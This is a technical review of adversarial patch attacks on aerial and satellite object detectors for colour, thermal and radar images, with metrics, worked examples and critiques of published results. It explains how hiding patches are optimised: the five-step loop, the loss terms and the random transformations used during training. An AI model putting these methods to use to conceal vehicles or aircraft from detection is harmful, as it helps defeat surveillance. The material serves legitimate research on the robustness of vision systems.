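# Adversarial attacks on object detectors in aerial and remote sensing imagery: optical, infrared and radar sensors compared

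## What do the three sensors record, and what counts as an attack?

An object detector is a neural network that marks where things are in an image and names them. Armed forces, mapping agencies and companies run detectors on images from drones, aircraft and satellites to find vehicles, ships and aircraft on the ground. There are far more of these images than people can inspect, so the network often searches them first and a human operator checks what it flags. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the image or the scene that makes the network miss an object, report one that is not there, or give an object the wrong name. A miss can be serious because, as Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, the operator is never shown an aircraft that the network overlooks.

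What an attacker can usefully change depends on what the sensor records, and the three main kinds of sensor record quite different things.

### Light, heat and echoes

A colour camera records reflected sunlight as red, green and blue values for each pixel. It needs daylight and a clear view of the ground. Paint, printed sheets and passing clouds all change what it records.

A thermal imager works at longer infrared wavelengths, where objects at everyday temperatures emit radiation. It records one brightness value per pixel, and a car with a warm engine can stand out from cool asphalt at midnight. Colour hardly affects the image, so to make a pattern that shows up in it, an attacker has to vary a surface's temperature or its emissivity, which is the fraction of an ideal emitter's thermal radiation that the surface emits at the same temperature.

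A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) antenna on an aircraft or satellite sends microwave pulses out to the side and receives their echoes. A processor combines the echoes from many points along the flight path into one image. Because SAR supplies its own microwave illumination, it works day and night and in all weather, according to Piksel's user guide *Radar Backscatter Satellite Data*.

The strength of the echo sets the brightness of a SAR pixel. Alaska Satellite Facility's *Common questions and answers about Synthetic Aperture Radar* explains that calm water looks black because it reflects the pulse away from the antenna, while rough ground looks brighter because it scatters some of the pulse back. Buildings, bridges and other man-made objects appear as bright spots because their faces meet at angles that return the pulse towards its source. Steep objects also cast black shadows where the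 beam cannot reach. The whole image is covered in speckle, a grain that appears even on a uniform field because the echoes from many small scatterers within one pixel reinforce or cancel each other. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points next to a dark patch, and ink on paper has almost no effect on how it looks to the radar.

### What a detector returns

A classifier gives a whole image one label, whereas a detector has to find an unknown number of objects, draw a box around each and name it. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the common designs do this. The network first proposes many candidate boxes. Each has a position and a size, an objectness score between 0 and 1 (the confidence that the box contains any object), and a probability for every class. One filter then drops candidates with low confidence,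 and a second, non-maximum suppression, removes near-duplicates among heavily overlapping boxes. The detector outputs the boxes that remain.

An attacker can target any of these numbers. If a box's objectness score falls below the threshold, the detector discards the box, even if the class probability for "aircraft" is still high. But to hide an aircraft, the attacker must suppress every candidate box that covers it, whereas fooling a classifier only requires changing a single label for the image.

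This difference matters a good deal for radar, where much of the research concerns automatic target recognition (ATR). ATR is a classification task: the network receives a small image already centred on one object and only has to name the object's type. An attack that makes such a network mistake one vehicle for another does not show whether a detector searching the whole scene would have missed the vehicle.

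### The change and its budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example". For an image x and a classifier f, they searched for the smallest change r that kept every pixel within its valid range and made f(x + r) equal a wrong label of their choice. The changes they found were hardly visible. In tests on handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time when random noise had made the digits barely readable. Changes computed against a specific network, about a sixteenth as strong as that noise, reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled networks that had not been used to compute them, an effect called transfer. Error rates on these other networks ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

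Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that such small changes can have large effects mainly because networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model, each pixel adds its value times a weight to the score. Shifting every pixel by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With tens of thousands of pixels, that reduction can be large even though no single pixel has changed noticeably.

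The usual definition gives the attacker a fixed budget:

f(x + δ) ≠ y, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct output, δ is the change and ε is the largest size allowed. Size means the largest change to any one pixel when p = ∞, the Euclidean length of the whole change when p = 2, and the number of pixels changed when p = 0. For a detector, y is a list of boxes and labels, so under this formula alone, even a trivial deviation from that list counts as a successful attack.

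### Changing the scene instead of the file

The formula also assumes that the attacker can edit the image after the sensor has taken it. That is a digital attack. Someone standing next to a truck cannot do this, and has to mount a physical attack:

output = detector(sensor(scene + change))

In the same notation, a digital attack is detector(sensor(scene) + change). Much of the difficulty in this field arises because a physical attacker must make the change before the sensor records the scene. The attacker controls only the change, not the detector, sensor, flight path, time of day or weather. The sensor then shrinks, blurs and recolours the change before it reaches the detector, and the attacker cannot correct the result.

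In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) studied attacks on images from a satellite that returns to the same place. They treated each overpass as a function t that turns the physical scene into an image, and looked for a single pattern r that would work across many overpasses despite changes in light and vegetation. They had no physical pattern to photograph, so they computed how r should look in each image, scaled it by the ground sample distance (the width of ground that one pixel covers), and pasted it over the scene. A pattern confined to one area of the image in this way is called an adversarial patch. It replaces pixels outright, so the attacker is limited mainly by how much area it covers.

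Their experiment was still digital. Pasting a patch into an image file is a digital test even if the patch's designer allowed for blur and changing light, and a rendered scene tests only a model of the sensor. Showing how a real sensor records the change requires building the object and imaging it. Digital and physical results are likely to differ most for infrared and radar, where an edited pixel can correspond to a temperature or an echo that no available material produces.

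### What the attacker wants and knows

Chow and colleagues separate three attack goals. Hiding lowers objectness scores until the boxes disappear. A false-alarm attack raises those scores so that the detector reports objects on empty ground. Mislabelling keeps the boxes but changes the class, so a military aircraft might be labelled as an airliner. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth goal, flooding the detector with so many candidate boxes that it runs too slowly to be useful.

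The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the detector's parameters and can compute exactly how each pixel affects each score. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the outputs, and must either learn from repeated queries or compute the change on a substitute network and hope that it transfers to the target. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, defend the white-box assumption as the worst case for the defender, and as realistic when the detector comes from open-source code. That is reasonable, but a white-box result is then closer to an upper limit on an attack's effect than to a prediction of it. Chow and colleagues computed digital changes on one detector, YOLOv3, and cut its accuracy score from 83% to under 1%. The same images lowered the score of a different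 detector, SSD300, only from 76% to 73%.

### One attack, several scores

That accuracy score is mean average precision (mAP). It depends on the overlap between reported and true boxes, measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A reported box usually counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision (AP) summarises precision over all levels of recall as the confidence threshold falls, and mAP is the mean of AP over the classes. Some papers also average over several IoU thresholds, so two mAP figures are not always comparable.

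Attack success rate (ASR) has an even looser definition. For hiding attacks, Chow and colleagues define it as the share of objects detected in the clean images that no longer have a sufficiently overlapping box after the attack. For false alarms, it is the share of images that gain boxes, and for mislabelling, it is the share of objects that keep their box but take on the chosen wrong label. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) avoids this ambiguity by reporting separate rates for objects that disappear, false detections and mislabelled objects.

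Du and colleagues measure the attack's effect on the objectness score itself. Their average objectness reduction rate (AORR) is the mean of (s − s′)/s across objects, where s and s′ are an object's scores before and after the attack. For filmed tests, they use the objectness score ratio (OSR), the mean score with the patch divided by the mean score without it, so a lower value means a stronger attack. Woo and Lee (2026) also use both measures in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*.

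A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. A detector discards boxes that score below 0.5. Before an attack, it finds all four cars in an image, each with a score of 0.90, and raises no false alarms.

| Car | Score after attack | IoU with the true box | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.9 | Found |
| B | 0.54 | 0.9 | Found |
| C | 0.81 | 0.4 | Box covers only part of the car |
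| D | 0.09 | 0.9 | Box discarded |

The box on car C overlaps too little to count, so C becomes both a missed car and a false alarm. From most to least confident, the boxes are C (wrong), A (right, precision 1/2) and B (right, precision 2/3). In its simplest form, AP averages those precisions over the four real cars, with zero for each missed car, which gives (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or 29%, down from 100% before the attack. The ASR is 50%, because C and D both count as hidden. If C's smaller box still passes as a match for AORR, the reductions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9, which average 40%.

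But an operator looking at the output would still see a box on three out of four cars. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of tests on pedestrians in road scenes, where patches often split or shrink a box without hiding the person. The paper counts an object as hidden only if no box touches it. By that rule, the attack hid one car in four. But the paper's published measure counts an image as a success if at least one object in it is hidden, so the attack here would score 100%.

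The ASR also depends on the threshold. If the operator lowers it to 0.05, the detector finds car D again and the ASR drops to 25%, while the AORR stays at 40%.

### From digits to aircraft

The first work on adversarial examples attacked classifiers by editing image files. Printed examples followed in 2016, and the adversarial patch in 2017. Czaja and colleagues applied the idea to satellite images in 2018, and *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2022) credits them with being first. They attacked a classifier that assigns whole scenes to land-use categories such as "hospital" or "crop field". Square patches 30 to 50 metres across forced the chosen wrong label in 11.9% to 53.1% of cases. The lowest rate came from the smallest patch fitted to a single picture of the site, and the highest from the largest patch fitted to four. These patches are very big for a modest success rate,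 although the attack had to work despite changes between overpasses.

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues moved from classification to detection in 2020, with patches meant to hide aircraft from YOLOv2, an earlier version of the same detector. A patch one tenth the width and height of the aircraft's box lowered AP to 37.8%, while a patch of random noise of the same size left it at 94.0%. This comparison makes the result convincing, because covering part of an aircraft with anything will make detection somewhat worse. However, the researchers treated the detector's own output on clean images as the truth, so clean images scored 100% by construction and aircraft it had never found were not counted. Like Czaja and colleagues, they did not print their patches. Du and colleagues printed patches a year later, for cars.

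*On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection* (Chen and Chu, 2024) sorts attacks first by sensor and then into digital and physical. In this scheme, an attacker changes visible appearance to mislead an optical sensor, thermal signature or infrared radiation to mislead an infrared one, and scattering or texture to mislead SAR. This division is sensible because it follows what the attacker can alter.

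The review's individual entries need more care. It lists Mixup-Attack as a physical attack on optical sensors, but the method edits image files to fool networks that classify or segment scenes. It also reports Du and colleagues' results as a "Mean Objectness Score" and an "Object Detection Success Rate", whereas their paper defines OSR and a normalised detection rate. The physical infrared attacks come mostly from work on detecting pedestrians, and Chen and Chu themselves call the attacks' feasibility for aerial detection uncertain. Most of the digital SAR attacks target recognition networks, which only name an object already centred in the image. Radar attacks on detectors have appeared since the review. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports missed ships, false alarms and lowered confidence, but offers physical construction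 only as a possibility.

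## What limits an attacker whose object is seen from above?

A truck seen from the air may fill anywhere from a dozen to several hundred pixels. It may appear at any angle, and haze, cloud or branches may lie between it and the sensor. The attacker usually cannot predict these conditions, which affect colour, thermal and radar images to very different degrees.

### How many pixels a panel gets

Take a square panel 1.2 m wide, lying flat beneath a camera that looks straight down. From a height h, a camera with field of view θ covers a strip of ground 2h·tan(θ/2) wide. Dividing that width by the number of pixels across the image, N, gives the ground sample distance g:

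g = 2h · tan(θ/2) / N

A panel of width w is w/g pixels across, where g is the width of ground each pixel covers. From a height of 60 m, a camera with a 40-degree field of view covers a strip of ground 43.7 m wide. In a colour image 4,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers 1.1 cm of that strip. Thermal cameras have far fewer pixels, and in an image 640 pixels wide each pixel covers 6.8 cm.

| Image | Ground per pixel | Panel width in pixels | Pixels on the panel |
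|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, 60 m | 1.1 cm | 110 | about 12,000 |
| Thermal, 60 m | 6.8 cm | 18 | about 310 |
| Colour, 300 m | 5.5 cm | 22 | about 480 |
| Thermal, 300 m | 34 cm | 3.5 | about 12 |
| Colour satellite | 30 cm | 4 | 16 |
| Radar | 50 cm | about 2 | about 6 |

A camera pixel records roughly the average of the light from the ground it covers. If the attacker designs the panel as a grid of 110 × 110 coloured squares, one for each pixel at 60 m, then from 300 m each pixel in the colour image covers 25 squares. If the squares alternate between black and white, nearly every pixel is grey. If their brightness is random, the variation between pixels drops to a fifth, because averaging 25 independent values divides their spread by √25. A pair of stripes, one light and one dark, must span at least two pixels to stay distinct, so at 300 m the colour image can hold at most 11 pairs across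 the panel, and the thermal image fewer than two. Lens blur and video compression remove more detail, leaving the detector with a few large areas of light and dark.

Echoes within a radar cell interfere with each other rather than simply averaging, which causes speckle. This interference depends on differences in distance of a few centimetres or less, so structure finer than a cell can still change the cell's brightness. However, the attacker gets only one brightness value per cell, and a slightly different flight path can alter that value.

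Fine patterns can also stop working long before they blur into grey. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, computed a patch 160 pixels wide on satellite images with 0.3 m pixels. At that scale the patch would be 48 m wide on the ground, but they printed their patches at 1.2 m, a fortieth of that width. In edited images, shrinking either the patch or the background to 89.5% of its size cancelled the patch's effect.

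Hartnett and colleagues also fixed printed panels to the roof of a Jeep and filmed it from a drone, mostly from about 120 m, but found no frame in which a panel worked. Close-up phone pictures of the prints did produce false detections, so printing alone had not ruined the patterns. They suspect scale, which is plausible. With the 40-degree lens from the example, the panel would be about 26 pixels wide in their 1,920-pixel video instead of 160. Randomly resizing the patch while computing it did not help, but the sizes ranged only from half to double, well short of that reduction. The lighting also differed between the close-ups and the flights, so it is another possible cause.

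In *EVD4UAV*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of altitude more cleanly. They collected 6,284 near-vertical drone images from 50, 70 and 90 m, with 90,886 labelled vehicles, and digitally pasted patches onto the roofs. The patches were 50, 40 and 30 pixels wide at the three heights, close to how a panel of constant size would shrink. On clean images, the detector Faster R-CNN scored about 95% mAP at every height. A patch computed against it cut this to 17.5% at 50 m, 29.0% at 70 m and 51.1% at 90 m. For YOLOv8, the scores under attack were 33.7%, 10.0% and 74.5%, so the effect does not always weaken steadily with height. Shrinking the patch from 30 to 20 pixels at 90 m brought YOLOv8 back to 98.6%. Because the patches were added digitally, these tests include the loss of pixels with height but not the effects of haze, printing or photographing a real patch.

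### Turned and tilted

A street camera nearly always sees a car upright, but from above the car can point in any direction, and a patch on its roof turns with it. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) tested a printed patch indoors among household objects, using an ordinary webcam. The patch still worked when tilted by up to about 40 degrees, but it failed when rotated by more than 20 degrees within the image plane, even though its designers had included rotations when computing it. If the same limit applied from the air, a camera arriving from a random direction would have a one in nine chance of seeing the patch at a rotation where it works. This is only a rough estimate, because the test involved one scene at close range.

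Viewing the panel at an angle also reduces the number of pixels it covers. At the same height of 60 m, a camera that views the panel at 45 degrees is 1.4 times as far from it and sees it foreshortened, so the 110 × 110 pixels become about 78 × 55. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports that its patches kept working on most of the model aircraft photographed from various angles and distances. Scale models reproduce the geometry well, but there is almost no air between the camera and the target.

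The same geometry applies to a thermal camera, but the object covers fewer pixels to begin with. A shiny surface adds a complication because its apparent temperature changes with the viewing angle, as it reflects different parts of its surroundings.

Radar images depend far more strongly on viewing direction. A smooth panel lying flat on a roof stays dark, as calm water does. The corner between a truck's side and the ground can return a strong echo when it faces the antenna, but the bright points this produces in the image fade or move if the truck turns a few degrees. A pattern of echoes that an attacker designs for one flight direction may not appear from another. The attacker's task is a little easier against satellites, because they repeat their tracks and view a given site from only a few directions.

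### Weather, light and things in the way

Chen and Chu list wires, cloud and rain among the obstacles that both attackers and defenders must allow for. How much each matters depends mostly on wavelength.

| Condition | Colour camera | Thermal imager | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick cloud | Hides the ground | Hides the ground | Little effect, except from heavy rain at short wavelengths |
| Haze | Washes out contrast and colour | Often milder, but humid air lowers contrast | Negligible |
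| Sun's shadow | Darkens part of a pattern | Cools the surface, and the trace outlasts the shadow | None, though tall objects block the radar beam |
| Tree canopy | Hides what lies beneath | Hides what lies beneath | Leaves scatter short wavelengths, while longer ones partly pass |
| Overhead wires | Thin lines across the pattern at close range | Often narrower than a pixel | Extra echoes from some directions |

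Thick cloud stops the attack on a camera, but it also hides the truck, so the attacker loses nothing. Haze is more awkward because the detector may still work when the pattern does not. If a fraction t of the panel's light reaches the camera, the recorded value is

recorded = t × panel + (1 − t) × haze

At t = 0.6, a black-and-white pattern keeps 60% of its contrast and its colours shift towards that of the haze. The truck loses the same proportion of its contrast, but a detector trained on hazy images may still recognise its outline. Woo and Lee simulated weather while computing their patches, but this did not reliably make the patches stronger. *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (2024) describes a method that matches the patch's appearance to the imaging conditions of the background during optimisation. The method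 was tested in rendered 3-D scenes.

Bright sun can disrupt a patch more than shade does. In the indoor test by Schack and colleagues, dimming the light made little difference, but the printed patch stopped working when the image was so overexposed that bright areas reached the maximum pixel value. They had deliberately fixed the exposure time, and a camera that adjusts its exposure would avoid some of this overexposure. The Jeep in the desert also had glare on its roof, and at times dust and trees covered part of it. Unlike uniform dimming, a branch across a panel hides some of the pattern and adds edges of its own.

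A thermal pattern also changes with the time of day. Thin metal heats quickly in the morning and cools quickly after sunset, while soil and asphalt change temperature more slowly. The contrast between metal and ground can therefore reverse, so a panel that looks bright in the afternoon may look dark before dawn. Cloud also affects the pattern, even when it is far from the line of sight. A clear sky is very cold at thermal wavelengths, so a surface with low emissivity, which reflects the sky, appears cold too. An overcast sky is warmer, which removes much of the surface's contrast with the ground.

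Movement blurs the attacker's pattern in camera images. A drone flying at 15 m/s travels 1.5 cm during an exposure of a thousandth of a second, or just over one colour pixel in the 60 m example. At dusk, an exposure ten times as long smears the pattern over about 14 pixels. Many uncooled thermal cameras take roughly a hundredth of a second to respond, so the pattern smears over about two of their larger pixels.

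SAR gathers its echoes over a much longer time and assumes that the scene stands still. It therefore draws a moving vehicle in the wrong place, shifted along the flight direction by

shift = distance × speed towards the radar / speed of the radar

If an aircraft flying at 100 m/s images a truck 10 km away that is approaching it at just 1 m/s, the truck appears 100 m from its true position. Objects arranged on the ground beside the truck would not shift, so they would appear about 100 m away from it in the image.

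These limits are easier to plan for if the attacker knows when the sensor will pass. Many imaging satellites follow published orbits, and optical ones often cross a site at about the same local time, which narrows the range of sun angles. Drones have no such schedule, so a colour pattern has to work in both morning and evening light, and a thermal pattern has to still work when its contrast reverses.

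### Patches that follow the object's size

Attackers usually handle this uncertainty by simulating it while computing the patch. *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this for aircraft size. Its method, Patch-Noobj, starts with a small square of random pixels. For every aircraft in the training images, it resizes the square in proportion to the aircraft's box, starting from a quarter of the box's width and height, and pastes it on. It then adjusts the pixels to lower the objectness score, repeating this over many images to produce a single pattern for aircraft of all sizes.

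Lu and colleagues computed the patch from a third of the aircraft images in three public collections of aerial and satellite images, and tested it on the rest. YOLOv3's AP for aircraft fell from 93.1% to 44.9% on DOTA, from 88.1% to 64.2% on NWPU VHR-10, and from 92.0% to 71.8% on RSOD. An earlier method for hiding pedestrians, with the same resizing rule, only lowered AP to 65.4% on DOTA, so Lu and colleagues' way of lowering the score clearly helped. It is hard to tell how much the resizing contributed, because the one patch they did not resize sat in a corner of the image, away from the aircraft.

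Lu and colleagues also varied the starting size of the patches. AP on DOTA was 62.3% with patches that began as 10 × 10 pixels, 44.9% with 30 × 30 and 49.0% with 50 × 50. Because the method resizes every patch to fit the aircraft, a larger starting size adds detail without covering more of the aircraft. The researchers attribute the weaker attack at 50 × 50 to noise-like pixels that appear in the larger patches.

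A printed panel has one physical size, so it can't be scaled to fit each aircraft, and it shrinks in the image as the camera climbs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues modelled this more directly in *Adversarial Patch Attack on Multi-Scale Object Detection for UAV Remote Sensing Images* (2022), using a scale factor that depends on the height recorded for each image. They took their images with a small drone at 25 to 120 m and attacked YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, first by editing the images and then with physical patches. The table gives success rates in per cent for the edited images at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

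| Height | Edited, more vulnerable detector | Edited, less vulnerable detector | Physical, YOLOv3 | Physical, YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–40 m | 96.0 | 49.3 | 45 | 44 |
| 45–60 m | 93.9 | 51.4 | 73 | 50 |
| 65–80 m | 95.2 | 56.6 | 60 | 50 |
| 85–100 m | 91.2 | 60.8 | 24 | 9 |
| 105–120 m | 87.3 | 81.5 | 12 | 0 |

The paper labels its figures for the physical patch as percentages but prints values between 0.00 and 0.73, which the table here treats as fractions. If they were percentages, the physical patch would have failed almost completely at every height. In the edited images, a random patch succeeded less than 2% of the time overall, so covering part of the object does not explain the result.

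Zhang and colleagues also ran Patch-Noobj on their images. Against the more vulnerable detector, its success rate rose from 40.0% in the lowest height band to 81.5% in the highest. They were testing a rival team's method and may not have got the best results from it, but the spread suggests that scaling a patch to the object does not by itself make it equally effective at all heights. Researchers are still working on this problem. *The Vanishing-Truth Patch* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) optimises a single patch across a continuous range of scales, again for YOLO-family detectors.

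### Patches that follow the object's heading

*DGA* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents Direction-Guided Attack, which accounts for the rotation of targets. Earlier methods generally kept the patch aligned with the image edges while computing it, but a patch on a real car turns with the car, which can appear at any angle. Direction-Guided Attack therefore rotates and scales the patch with each target, keeping its orientation relative to the car fixed. It jointly optimises the patch for low detection confidence, printable colours and smooth colour transitions. The pattern must still work at every angle in the image, but the optimisation no longer includes combinations that cannot occur, such as a patch that still points north after the car has turned east.

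To do this, the researchers needed to know which way each car was facing. Ordinary rotated boxes do not record this, because a box looks the same when turned by 180 degrees. They therefore collected a dataset, SJTU-4K, whose labels give each car's heading over the full 360 degrees. They flew a drone at 20 places on a university campus, at nine heights from 20 to 120 m and with varying camera angles. Cutting the images into 1,024-pixel squares gave 10,260 training images with 57,172 cars and 6,345 test images with 19,969 cars.

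Zhou and colleagues tested the patches on scale models and at full size, and report that their method outperformed earlier ones. The dataset is sound for measuring the effect of heading, but it covers only one campus, so its range of backgrounds is limited. The method also suits cameras better than radar, because it relies on rotating an image of the patch, and a vehicle's radar echoes at a new heading are not a rotated copy of the old ones.

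### When the view from above helps the attacker

The best surface for a patch is usually visible from above. Sun, Guo and colleagues chose near-vertical images partly because a printed patch is easy to place on a vehicle's roof. A roof is fairly flat, and vehicles parked nearby do not hide it from an overhead camera. At street level, the attacker would have to cover several sides to keep the pattern in view. A flat roof is much less useful against radar, because it appears dark in the image.

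Small objects also give the detector less detail to use. In a 0.3 m satellite image, a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide covers about 15 × 6 pixels, and the 1.2 m panel covers 16 of those 90 pixels. The panel covers the same share of the car from any height, but at low altitude the detector can also use the windows, mirrors and outline of the bonnet. Zhang and colleagues' edited images give this idea some support, since success against the less vulnerable detector rose from 49.3% to 81.5% as the drone climbed. But the physical patches did worst at those greater heights. Having few pixels is much more useful to an attacker who can set their values by editing the file than to one using a physical patch, whose pixel values also depend on the camera and the air.

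Dense parking can also help the attacker. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* that overhead images favour attacks that change only small regions, because objects cluster in some places and most of the image is empty. Some of the digital patches that Hartnett and colleagues tested suppressed detections beyond their own edges, so a patch between two parked vehicles might hide both. How much this helps depends on what the attacker wants to hide. Concealing one truck among forty may be enough if that truck is the one that matters, but an analyst counting vehicles would still see that the car park was busy.

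## How is a pattern made that hides an object from a colour camera?

A computer program makes the pattern by starting from random pixels and adjusting them over thousands of rounds, each time in the direction that lowers a detector's confidence score for the object. Most work on aerial images adapts a method that Thys and colleagues published in 2019 for hiding people from surveillance cameras.

### One round of the optimisation

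The attacker needs a copy of the detector and a set of images with the objects already marked. Du and colleagues used 500 drone images of a car park and 780 images of a street, while Adhikari and colleagues used 2,200 image tiles containing aircraft. A round has five steps:

1. The program pastes the current pattern on or beside every marked object in a batch of images.
2. It varies each pasted copy at random, changing its size, angle, brightness and contrast and adding noise.
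3. The detector processes the images and returns candidate boxes with objectness scores.
4. The program combines the highest score with two penalties into a single number, the loss.
5. It calculates how the loss would change if each pixel of the pattern changed slightly (the gradient), and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Unlike ordinary training, which adjusts a network's parameters, this process keeps the parameters fixed and changes only the patch. The original method repeats the cycle 10,000 times, according to *We Can Always Catch You* (2021). Adhikari and colleagues needed about 30 hours per patch on one consumer graphics card, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. The fifth step requires access to the detector's parameters, which makes this a white-box attack.

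Researchers call the use of random changes in the second step expectation over transformation:

P* = the P that minimises E[ L(x, t, P) ]

P is the pattern, x is a training image, t is a random set of changes, and L is the loss after pasting the changed pattern into the image. E is the average over all images and changes. The program cannot calculate E exactly, so it estimates E from a new random batch in each round. Because the method minimises an average, the finished pattern may still fail in some of the conditions it was trained on.

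The attacker has to choose how widely to vary those conditions. Du and colleagues rotated their patches by up to 20 degrees either way, scaled contrast by 0.8 to 1.2, and shifted brightness by up to a tenth of the full range. They also added simulated rain, snow, fog and autumn leaves. Adhikari and colleagues rotated theirs through the full 360 degrees, and the program produced mostly circular patterns, which look much the same from any direction. This makes the patch easier to place but rules out many designs that might have worked better at a known angle.

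Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rust-Style Patch*, tested printed patches at ground level. Simulating physical conditions when making the patches raised the success rate from 22.0% to 70.6%. The tests do not show how well the patches work in conditions that the simulation leaves out, such as a much greater height.

### What the loss rewards

Du and colleagues give the loss as

L(P) = max objectness + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P)

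NPS is a non-printability score, TV is total variation, and δ and γ set how much the two penalties count.

The objectness term in the loss makes the patch hide objects, and it depends only on the most confident box in the image. If three aircraft score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the gradient comes entirely from the first until its score drops below 0.7, and then from whichever box scores highest. Optimising the patch this way can be slow when an image contains dozens of aircraft. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* therefore uses more of the detected objects at once, and reports that this makes the patch stronger and quicker to compute.

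*CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) averages the objectness scores of all the boxes that the detector reports. In the example, each round would lower all three scores. The training threshold is 0.4, so an aircraft whose score falls below this drops out of the average, and later rounds target the aircraft that the detector still reports.

The non-printability score penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce:

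NPS(P) = Σ min ‖p − c‖

For each pixel, the program finds the nearest colour in a list of printable colours, and it adds up the distances to get a score. Suppose a pixel is pure screen green, with red, green and blue values of (0, 1, 0), but the closest ink is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). That pixel adds 0.51 to the score. The optimisation favours lower scores, which pushes the pixel's colour towards the ink's.

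Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) point out in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* that the list of colours is usually generic. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out what their own printer could produce, then restricted the optimisation to those colours. For comparison, they computed a second patch with an evenly spaced set of digital colours and otherwise the same settings.

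The printable colours made the attack stronger against three of six segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and weaker against two of four detectors. In further tests, the choice of hues mattered more than the number of inks or how vivid they were. But the scenes were rendered, and with either set of colours the patch beat a control patch of the same size by at most 2.6 percentage points on any detector. That effect is small, so the comparison is weak evidence of how printing limits an attack on detectors.

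Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(P) = Σ √((p[u,v] − p[u+1,v])² + (p[u,v] − p[u,v+1])²)

A row of black (0) and white (1) pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. If a distant camera averages the pixels in pairs, the first row becomes uniform grey and the second keeps its black and white halves. A penalty on total variation therefore favours patterns with larger areas of a single colour, which are more likely to remain visible in the camera's image.

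Lian and colleagues tested five weights for this penalty, from 0 to 150, using printed patterns and model aircraft. The pattern lost much of its effect when photographed if the penalty was small or absent, and became too simple to fool the detector if the penalty was very large. They chose a weight of 1.5. In their version of the loss, Woo and Lee use a weight of 2.5 for this penalty and only 0.01 for non-printability.

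Those weights make sense only if the code divides each penalty by the number of pixels, but the published formulas are plain sums. By those formulas, a patch of 200 × 160 pixels in which neighbours differ by 0.1 would have a total variation of about 13,600 over three colour channels, while the objectness score cannot exceed 1. The program would therefore smooth the patch into a single colour, regardless of the effect on the detector's score.

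Shrestha and colleagues deal with fine detail more directly, by blurring the pattern to match the aerial image's resolution before pasting it in. Their pattern has 256 pixels across 2 m, and each image pixel covers 5.6 cm, so about seven pattern pixels fit across one image pixel. The blur stops the optimisation from relying on detail that the camera could not record.

### A small patch on the aircraft

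The simplest arrangement is to place the patch on the object. Adhikari and colleagues tested the small patch already described, a larger patch, and a patch placed beside the aircraft, all on 850 test tiles from DOTA. They again count the detector's own output on clean images as an AP of 100%.

| Patch | Share of the aircraft's box | AP with noise | AP with optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
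| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch hides nearly every aircraft, but about half of that effect comes from covering part of the aircraft, since a patch of random noise achieves that much. The small patch is more interesting because it covers so little. On a fighter jet 15 m long and 10 m wide, it would measure 1.5 m², compared with 6 m² for the large one.

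Size also affects which pattern works, so an attacker can't simply shrink a large design and expect the same result. When the researchers shrank the large pattern to the size of the small patch, it lowered AP by 23.6 points more than noise did, compared with 56.2 points for the pattern computed for that size.

All these figures come from edited images. Adhikari and colleagues argue that a printed patch would probably have a similar effect, because they varied the patch's appearance during training and similar patches had hidden people in real tests. But people in front of a surveillance camera fill far more of the image than aircraft do from above. Hartnett and colleagues' printed panels also failed on a Jeep filmed from a drone. Without a test from the air, Adhikari and colleagues are too optimistic.

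### Why the surrounding ground matters

A pattern can hide an aircraft without touching it, because a detector's score for an object also depends on the pixels around it. A typical layer of the detector combines each position with its immediate neighbours in a 3 × 3 square. The next layer does the same with those results, so information from farther away reaches each position. After 20 such layers, one output depends on an area 41 pixels wide, and the steps that shrink the image inside the network make this area much larger. A car in a satellite image may be only 15 pixels long, so most of the pixels that influence its score can belong to the ground around it.

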